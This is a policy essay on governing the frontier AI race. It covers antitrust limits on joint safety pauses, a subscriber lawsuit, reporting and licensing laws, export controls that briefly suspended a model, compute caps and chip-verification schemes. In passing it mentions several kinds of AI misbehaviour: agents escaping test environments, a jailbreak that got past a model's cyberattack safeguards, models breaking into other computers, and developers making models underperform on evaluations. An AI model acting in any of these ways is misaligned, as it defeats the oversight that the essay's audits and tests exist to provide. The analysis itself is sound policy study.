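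Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by whether it helps or harms competition, which makes it hard to defend one on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the engineers were arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who told a judge that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would do better to argue that customers want trustworthy AI and that the agreement helps to supply it. But a slowdown would also protect many people who never buy AI, and courts usually count only benefits in the affected market.

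Courts are more likely to allow a restraint on competition if it supports a legitimate joint project. For example, partners who start a business together may promise not to compete with it. If the promise is reasonably necessary to the project, courts call it "ancillary" and weigh its effects rather than condemn it outright. Judge William Howard Taft drew this distinction in 1898, in the case against the iron-pipe makers who later merged.

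### Security threats, safety tests and training limits

Developers who warned each other about new attacks on their models, or about agents that had escaped from a test environment, would face little legal risk under section 1, because each could still train, price and release its models as it liked. Sharing launch dates or the capabilities of unreleased models would be riskier, because competitors could use that information to coordinate without an explicit agreement. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

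Common safety tests are usually lawful too. If developers agree on how to measure whether a model helps people to make pathogens, buyers can compare products, and each developer can still decide what to do about its result. But some companies may write the tests to exclude others. In 1980, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The largest of them lost the resulting antitrust suit, *Allied Tube* (1988), in the Supreme Court. Developers of closed models could similarly adopt a rule that a developer must be able to withdraw any model it releases, which would exclude all open-weight models. Such a rule has a serious safety argument behind it, so a court would find it hard to tell whether the developers adopted it for safety or to shut out competitors.

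A joint limit on training runs is much harder to defend. If the three largest developers agreed that none would train a model above a set amount of compute for a year, restricting training would be the agreement's whole purpose. A court might condemn it outright as a limit on output. Judges often prefer to weigh the benefits and harms of an unfamiliar kind of agreement, but the developers would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers*.

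A short pause after a specific discovery would be easier to justify. One form of cooperation that Felstead (2026) lists in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* is an agreement to pause development if a model breaches a safety threshold. Suppose several laboratories tested their models together and found that every model could escape by the same method. A promise to delay release for six weeks while they fixed the flaw might count as ancillary to the testing. Even so, Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause with verification.

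### Europe's car-emissions cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding over cleaner diesel engines. From 2009 to 2014 the two companies had held technical meetings with Daimler about a system that injects a liquid called AdBlue into a car's exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The three companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how much of the liquid a car would typically use. They also let each other know that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

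The US Justice Department had made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued the country's four largest car makers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled the same year.

The car makers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas Amodei wants to hold back a dangerous one until protection catches up. But companies that meet to set a minimum standard also learn their rivals' plans, and the minimum easily becomes a maximum once everyone knows that nobody will exceed it. AI developers who agreed on safety tests might each stop paying for safety work that the tests don't measure.

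The Commission accepted some of what the car makers had discussed, namely a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. Neither stopped a company from building a cleaner car. EU law can also allow an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A short pause by AI companies might meet these conditions, but the companies would have to prove all four.

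### The replies to Amodei

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers to new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Other current and former officials mostly said existing law was good enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several of them. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any leading laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, pointed out that existing laws cover dangerous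 and defective products.

These are good answers about sharing information about threats and writing tests, but they don't establish that a joint limit on training would be lawful. Kanter's answer suggests he thinks such a limit is unnecessary.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post. Sacks argued that the two companies form a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without permission or a cartel. They also have commercial reasons to be careful, since they could face lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

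But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Read literally, this recommends an agreement between two leading competitors, which could violate section 1. If he meant that each company should slow down alone, that would be legal, but competition would make it difficult. Leading models in 2026 often lost first place within weeks or months, so a company that slowed down alone might soon fall behind while others kept building more capable models.

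Altman agreed with Amodei about the pace but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before acting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the same objection in economic terms. A company that accepts a costly restriction gains an advantage only if the state also imposes it on competitors. Economists call seeking such rules "raising rivals' costs". The objection is a reason to examine the details of any proposal, but it doesn't prove that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

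Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but say that the companies could hold safety talks under a different structure. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition itself reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs say coordination began with the July statement, but trace the alleged agreement mostly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the essay. They argue that subscribers get less for their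 money if the models improve more slowly. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. The executives endorsed a goal without naming a speed, a date or a limit. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new policy, even one that would reduce competition. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger flagship models, which you would not expect from a working cartel, although they might have released them sooner without one. The plaintiffs could find better evidence in private messages, perhaps including records of the safety talks Lehane described.

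The suit's legal principle is stronger than its facts. According to CBS News, the plaintiffs say the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That is close to the ruling in *Professional Engineers* and would be a serious argument against a real agreement to limit training runs.

### What existing procedures protect

In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical details such as the signatures of malicious software and ways to defend against it. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle how the law treats coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

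Companies with a more ambitious plan can describe it in writing to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter reduces the risk of a federal case, but the department can change its mind. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, as the four subscribers did. The leadership of the department's Antitrust Division was also changing, since Trump had nominated Adam Candeub in July to head it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

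The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later expanded, gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh such projects' effects on competition instead of condemning them outright, and companies that notify the government in time owe successful plaintiffs their actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, except where necessary to protect shared secrets. Developers could use it for a joint safety laboratory, but it would not protect an agreement to limit their separate training runs.

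Informal approval from officials would offer little protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said officials had known of the programme and encouraged it, but they had not obtained approval through the procedure Congress had set out.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes close to the waiver Amodei wants. It lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Because the Act exists mainly to help industry produce what the country needs, using it to restrict AI training would probably lead to a legal challenge.

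Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for threat sharing and tests, but none of these routes reliably protects a joint limit on training. The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance, though none appears to have come out by early December 2026. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether existing law was enough or agencies should clarify it (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

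### Whether an exemption would prevent dominance

An exemption helps only if developers would slow down together but not alone. A simple game shows when that is true. Two developers each choose to pause or race. Getting ahead is worth *V*, and each has an even chance of it if both make the same choice. If one races, it gets ahead for certain, and there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs each of them *L*. If both race, the probability rises to *q*. Racing against a developer that pauses is worthwhile when

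*pL* < *V*/2,

and racing against one that races is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*)*L* < *V*/2.

The table takes *V* = 100, *p* = 10% and *q* = 15%, and gives one developer's expected payoff.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Both pause | It races, the other pauses | It pauses, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 70 | −30 | 5 |
| 700 | 50 | 30 | −70 | −55 |
| 1,200 | 50 | −20 | −120 | −130 |

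When the loss is 300, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both paused. Only an agreement with penalties would hold them back. When the loss is 700, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable evidence of what the other is doing might be enough to stop the race. When the loss is 1,200, each would pause even if the other raced, as Sacks recommends. A larger prize makes racing more attractive, so if *V* doubles to 200, developers facing a loss of 700 would both race. A decisive strategic advantage would be a very large prize, so developers are less likely to hold back voluntarily when one is possible, which is also when restraint matters most.

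The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, including a case in which the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. That is a serious problem for an agreement among American companies. If they halved their pace and everyone else maintained theirs, a four-month lead would disappear in eight months. Followers that rely on copying the leaders would also slow somewhat, so the lead might last longer.

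The form of the limit also affects who ends up ahead. If every developer works at half speed, a laboratory twice as capable as its nearest rival stays twice as capable, though courts and legislatures get more time to respond. A shared cap on capability does more to prevent dominance because the followers can catch up while the leader waits.

A secret violation of an agreement to slow down could be hard to detect, because from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for customers. If capability doubled every four months, a company that kept working through a year-long pause would become eight times as capable while its compliant rivals stood still. A poorly verified agreement could therefore help create the dominant developer it was supposed to prevent.

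To verify and enforce a slowdown, the companies would have to monitor each other's compute and punish cheating. They could use the same powers to keep prices high or prevent newcomers from getting chips. If they could also stop outsiders from exceeding the limit, they would start to resemble a singleton, even if each company kept its own name and shareholders.

An exemption for limited safety conversations is therefore much less risky than one for joint limits, but it would do less to end the race. If developers need a binding limit, a public authority has a better claim to set it than the companies that would profit from it.

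### Safeguards

Mondaq recommends that companies define a collaboration narrowly, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible and keep making their own decisions. It also recommends that they set rules for who may take part and check whether the arrangement could exclude competitors. For common safety tests, this would mean letting smaller developers and makers of open-weight models help write the tests, and leaving every company free to adopt stricter ones.

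Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a model for agreements that come closer to a joint limit. It requires government supervision and a record of meetings. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and the agreements eventually expire. A short term would matter a great deal for AI, because the leading companies may change within two years.

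Other changes would help cautious developers without letting them coordinate more widely. The Justice Department could promise to answer business review requests within weeks. Felstead suggests new laws modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research. These could, for example, spare companies from triple damages over a short pause they had disclosed to the government in advance.

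The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective way to slow the field, because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress imposed such a limit directly, the companies would not need to agree on one, and obeying it would not violate section 1. Ferguson's worry would remain, because the largest developers could still lobby for a limit that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves.

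## Licences, audits and limits on computing power

A government that wants to limit the leading AI developer needs a rule it can enforce. In 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether anyone could write one. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected to the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded. The institute considered regulation unnecessary because it thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI safe. It also expected any rules Congress passed to be unworkable.

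Hibbard answered that the most powerful AI would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the owners of those computers, not the researchers, would choose its aims. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political or military power. He thought only democratic regulation, backed by a strong public movement, could force such owners to protect everyone else.

On 26 May, Yudkowsky replied by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no previous advocate of AI regulation had been able to name one.

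Three days later, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed a rule for any learning machine that can perform at least *N* operations per second. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Developers would initially have to train the machine to value only human happiness, as measured by software that recognises happiness in faces, voices and body language.

He also described two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project could build such machines. Under the looser one, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied. Powerful chips would not work in large clusters without an inspection certificate, or manufacturers could sell them only to inspected data centres. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites would do the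 same abroad.

Hibbard's enforcement plan has held up better than the rule it was meant to enforce. Yudkowsky later objected that a powerful AI trained to produce smiles might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. But the plan's computing limit is out of date. Hibbard chose 10¹⁵ operations per second as a limit that ordinary software would rarely reach, and that is roughly the speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Recent laws instead base their thresholds on the total number of operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which ten thousand H100s would take about 29 days to perform if each ran at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

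In an earlier email with the same subject line, Hibbard (2003) accepted that regulation would come too late if machines went from intelligent to superintelligent before the public could react. But he expected that step to take years or decades, which would leave time to regulate.

Yudkowsky asked for a rule that would make AI safer. One can pose the same challenge to a rule meant to keep one developer from pulling far ahead, by asking what would trigger it, what it would require, and whether it would stop the leader.

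### Reporting and audit laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The last duty covers a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself, a case that monopoly law can do little about. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $25 billion takes in about every 21 minutes.

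New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed that ban. Illinois also has a reporting and audit law. Audits can reveal that a company has broken its safety promises, but no company's promises include staying close to its competitors.

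The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine such models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

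A withdrawal order would cost a leading developer a lot of money, but the developer could keep training models. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble exempts most models that a company uses only internally. So a laboratory that took the lead without releasing its models would have little to fear from the Commission until it wanted European customers.

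The US government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, and hire an outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December, and that they "will aim to" have a committee of independent board members review compliance by 31 January 2027.

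The Accord might help prevent accidents, particularly if auditors catch models breaking into other computers. But it sets no limit on capability, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, may propose something firmer. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter calls for it to consider a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself.

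As of early December 2026, none of these American or European rules limits how capable a developer's models may become, how fast they may improve, or how far ahead of its rivals the developer may get.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government briefly stopped the leading model in June 2026, using a law meant for exports. Anthropic's Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index on 9 June. Three days later, the company received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down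 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

So a government did order the suspension, although its order named only foreign users. It was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a "trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger.

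The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

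The legal theory may not survive a court challenge. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter controlled the models rather than particular answers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also describes the government's authority as open to debate. No judge ruled on the question, because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

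On 26 June, the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks, and to work with the government on standards for future models. In the same weeks, at the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved.

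The leading model went off sale within hours of the letter, faster than any antitrust remedy has ever taken effect, and stayed off for 19 days. But the order limited who could use the models, and Anthropic's American staff could keep working on the next one. On the government's theory, even a laboratory with no customers would need a licence before its foreign researchers could use its own system. That could slow a laboratory with many foreign researchers.

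The department could act quickly because it had wide discretion. It published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, and neither side explained which technical changes had satisfied the department. An official with that much freedom could hold back the leading company or its rivals. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

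### Licences for training and release

Several bills in Congress would create such a process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

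The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to passing Yudkowsky's test. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, as Hibbard's inspectors would have, and would test a model before the company used it, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities or the resources developers put into building them. It could also require a level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

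These powers could stop a leader that never sold anything. Their main weakness is delay, because most of the Act's provisions would begin 18 months after it passed. With a four-month doubling time, capability would grow by a factor of

2^(18/4) ≈ 23

in the meantime. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, which would cover part of the gap. Evaluators would also have trouble measuring capability growth if a developer could make its models perform worse on the tests.

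Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in a bill introduced in September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would need permission to build advanced models and separate approval to deploy them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the department could order a dangerous system taken offline, and that people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) reports that the bill would restrict any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the review process was running.

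| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What triggers it | Strongest power | Does it reach a model kept private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | In force | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Fines up to $1 million | Yes, but only through risk summaries |
| EU AI Act | In force | Sale in the EU; strictest above 10²⁵ operations | Withdrawal from the EU market | Mostly not |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A company's signature | None | Yes, if the company keeps its promise |
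| Export-control letter | Lifted in June | A national security concern | Ban on foreign users | Yes, for foreign staff |
| MONITOR | Bill | Release of an advanced model | Refusal of approval | Not before release |
| SAFE | Draft | Internal or external use | Limits on the growth of capability | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | Advanced development, with a pause above 10²⁵ operations | Ban, with prison terms | Yes |

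AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but that Trump opposes anything that might hold back the AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for some rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

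### How a cap on compute would work

A cap on training compute is simpler to write than a limit on capability, since regulators can count chips and hours. It would also hold the leader and its followers to the same maximum, so the richest company could no longer win by training on a larger scale. But a fixed cap weakens as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, the rate Goldstein and Salib cite for costs, then after *m* months a capped run achieves what once took

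2^(*m*/8)

times as much. That is 8 times after two years and 64 times after four. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to halve the cap every eight months, and the runs it was looking for would keep getting smaller. One that takes 10,000 chips a month now would need only about 160 chips four years later.

If the leader kept its better methods secret, a cap on computing power could preserve its lead, because followers could no longer make up for worse methods by using more chips.

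Training is only one use of compute. A developer could train a model just below a limit on training compute, then run thousands of copies of it to do AI research. To slow recursive self-improvement, a cap would have to count the compute that a company uses for all its research, including experiments. A regulator would need the company's internal records to measure that total.

### Changing the prize

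Governments could also make winning the race less attractive. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only one wins the main prize. They find that only the most competitive teams take part, so the number of teams will always be small. If teams can also win an intermediate prize, such as by selling a system that falls short of AGI, someone is more likely to reach AGI. Naudé and Dimitri recommend government purchases and taxes on AI, which would reduce the winner's gain, raise the amount of research needed to compete and encourage teams to cooperate.

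A simpler contest than theirs shows how such policies might affect a lead. Two developers do amounts of research *x*₁ and *x*₂, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total. Research costs the leader 1 per unit and the follower 1.5. For a prize *V*, the amounts at which neither wants to change are

*x*₁ = 1.5*V*/2.5² = 0.24*V* and *x*₂ = *V*/2.5² = 0.16*V*.

So the leader wins with probability 0.24/0.40, or 60%. If the government takes half the prize in tax, both do half as much research, which slows the race but leaves the leader's chance at 60%.

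The tax might even keep the follower from entering. With a prize of 100, the follower expects a profit of 16, and the tax cuts this to 8. If entry alone costs 10, the follower now stays out and the leader has no competitor.

A government could instead buy from two suppliers, as armed forces sometimes do. Suppose it splits the prize of 100 so that the winner gets 80 and the loser 20. Both developers now compete for a difference of 60, so they do 40% less research than before. The follower's expected profit, before entry costs, rises to

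20 + 0.16 × 60 = 29.6,

and it has good reason to stay in the race. The purchases could also carry safety conditions. For someone worried about a singleton, this is better than a tax, because it slows the race and keeps a second developer in business.

Taxes and procurement both depend on the government being able to change what the winner gets. It can do this by taxing profits and by choosing whose software to buy, since it buys a lot. But a developer that expected a decisive strategic advantage would also expect to be able to avoid paying taxes, and no contract for second place would be worth nearly as much as that advantage. Both policies therefore work best on companies that mainly want to earn money.

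### Whether regulation helps the leaders

Companies are accused of asking for regulation to protect themselves, but well-meant rules can also favour large companies by accident. The best-known evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside companies, or vendors, each used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement.

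In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and Google's and Facebook's vendors gained relative to the rest. Consent pop-ups did not explain the increase.

The study measured concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. If three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is

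50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800.

Shares of 60%, 24% and 16% would give 4,432, an increase of about 17%. The real market had far more than three vendors, but the example shows the rough size of the increase.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels. But the effect persisted in advertising, the category that privacy regulators watched most closely, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement contributed substantially to it.

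The GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones, whereas the new AI laws mostly exempt small developers. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $25 billion and half from one with $100 million, but California's main duties don't begin until a developer's revenue reaches $500 million. The websites also dropped small vendors because they could easily do without them, while a bank that uses a frontier model has only a few to choose from. The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated AI would become under California's law.

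The study is more relevant to licensing. A bank might well prefer a developer with a government licence and a long record of clean audits, just as websites stayed with vendors they knew. Licensing could also keep a newcomer out of the market, whereas the GDPR only made business harder for newcomers. Hibbard's embedded inspectors would be a serious burden for a laboratory with 30 employees. A regulator could reduce the disadvantage to newcomers by paying for inspections, setting deadlines for its own decisions and setting stricter requirements for the companies with the most compute. It could not remove the disadvantage entirely, because a cautious regulator will sometimes refuse or delay a newcomer that would have caught up with the leader.

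### Whether regulation stops at the border

Kupor argues that slowing American developers would not stop other countries from advancing, since there is "no magical kill switch". California and the EU can set terms for companies that do business there, and Washington can control what American companies build and export, but none of them can order a Chinese laboratory to stop training in China. If the leader were American and its closest rival Chinese, a strict American law might simply put China ahead.

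Hibbard called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies, being richer, would build a safe AI first. He also thought that projects evading regulation would progress more slowly because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network use. That seems right for a company operating illegally in a country that enforces its laws, but a project backed by its own government would not need to hide within that country.

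The usual reply is that powerful AI needs chips, and few companies can make them. Hibbard made this point in 2003, noting that chips are everywhere but few factories make them. The supply is even more concentrated now. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI processors, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those processors need. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is therefore easier to control than data or ideas, which anyone can copy. A few governments acting together could limit how many advanced chips the rest of the world gets.

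The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. These export controls are the closest thing in force to a cap on computing power, but they apply to foreign rivals, so if they work they protect the lead of American developers. They also change with the government's priorities. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each were as fast as an H100, and someone could link them all and run them at 40% of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

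Chinese developers had also used restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. A week later it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and six other firms in the region. A proposal in Congress would go further and bar Chinese customers for good from buying top-end chips or using them remotely.

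The controls have raised costs for Chinese laboratories but have not put the frontier out of reach. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was close behind the best American models in July 2026. Longer and stricter controls might widen the gap, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Such an industry would weaken later controls and leave the United States with less to offer in a negotiation.

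A verified international limit would have to bind the United States as well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. Members would track AI chips, gather them in places inspectors can monitor, and check how their owners use them.

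Yonadav Shavit worked out how such checks might function in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. Chips would occasionally record a small fingerprint of the weights they were processing. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat short pieces of them to see whether they matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would only need a random sample of chips. If a secret training run used a fraction *q* of all the registered chips, a check of *k* of them would find at least one from that run with probability

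1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If a run used 10,000 chips out of a million, or 1%, checking 299 chips would give a 95% chance of detecting it. Inspectors could check that many in a few days, provided the recording could not be switched off and companies let foreign inspectors see their most valuable secrets.

The calculation covers only registered chips. A state that had hidden 10,000 chips before the registry opened could train on them without any risk of being caught by the sampling. Inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory onwards and account for the millions already sold. Even Nvidia may not know where all its chips end up, given the allegations against Megaspeed, which was one of its major customers.

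## Whether a government-run project would avoid the risk

A government that doubts it can control private AI developers could build the most advanced systems itself, take over the companies that build them, or join other states in a shared project. Any of these might stop a company from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But a state already has an army, police and courts, so it could become a singleton with a smaller lead in AI than a company would need.

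### Forms of state control

The main proposals differ in who would direct the research and whether rival laboratories would survive.

| Form | Closest example or proposal | Who directs the research | Do rival laboratories remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national project | The atomic bomb project | The government | Yes, unless it closes them or takes their chips |
| Nationalization | Ackerman's 2026 proposal | The government | Only if it keeps them separate |
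| Part ownership | The US stake in Intel | The company | Yes, but with a shared owner |
| State direction | Makers of military aircraft | The company, within government orders | Yes |
| International consortium | CERN, Intelsat | The member governments | Yes, unless members ban them |

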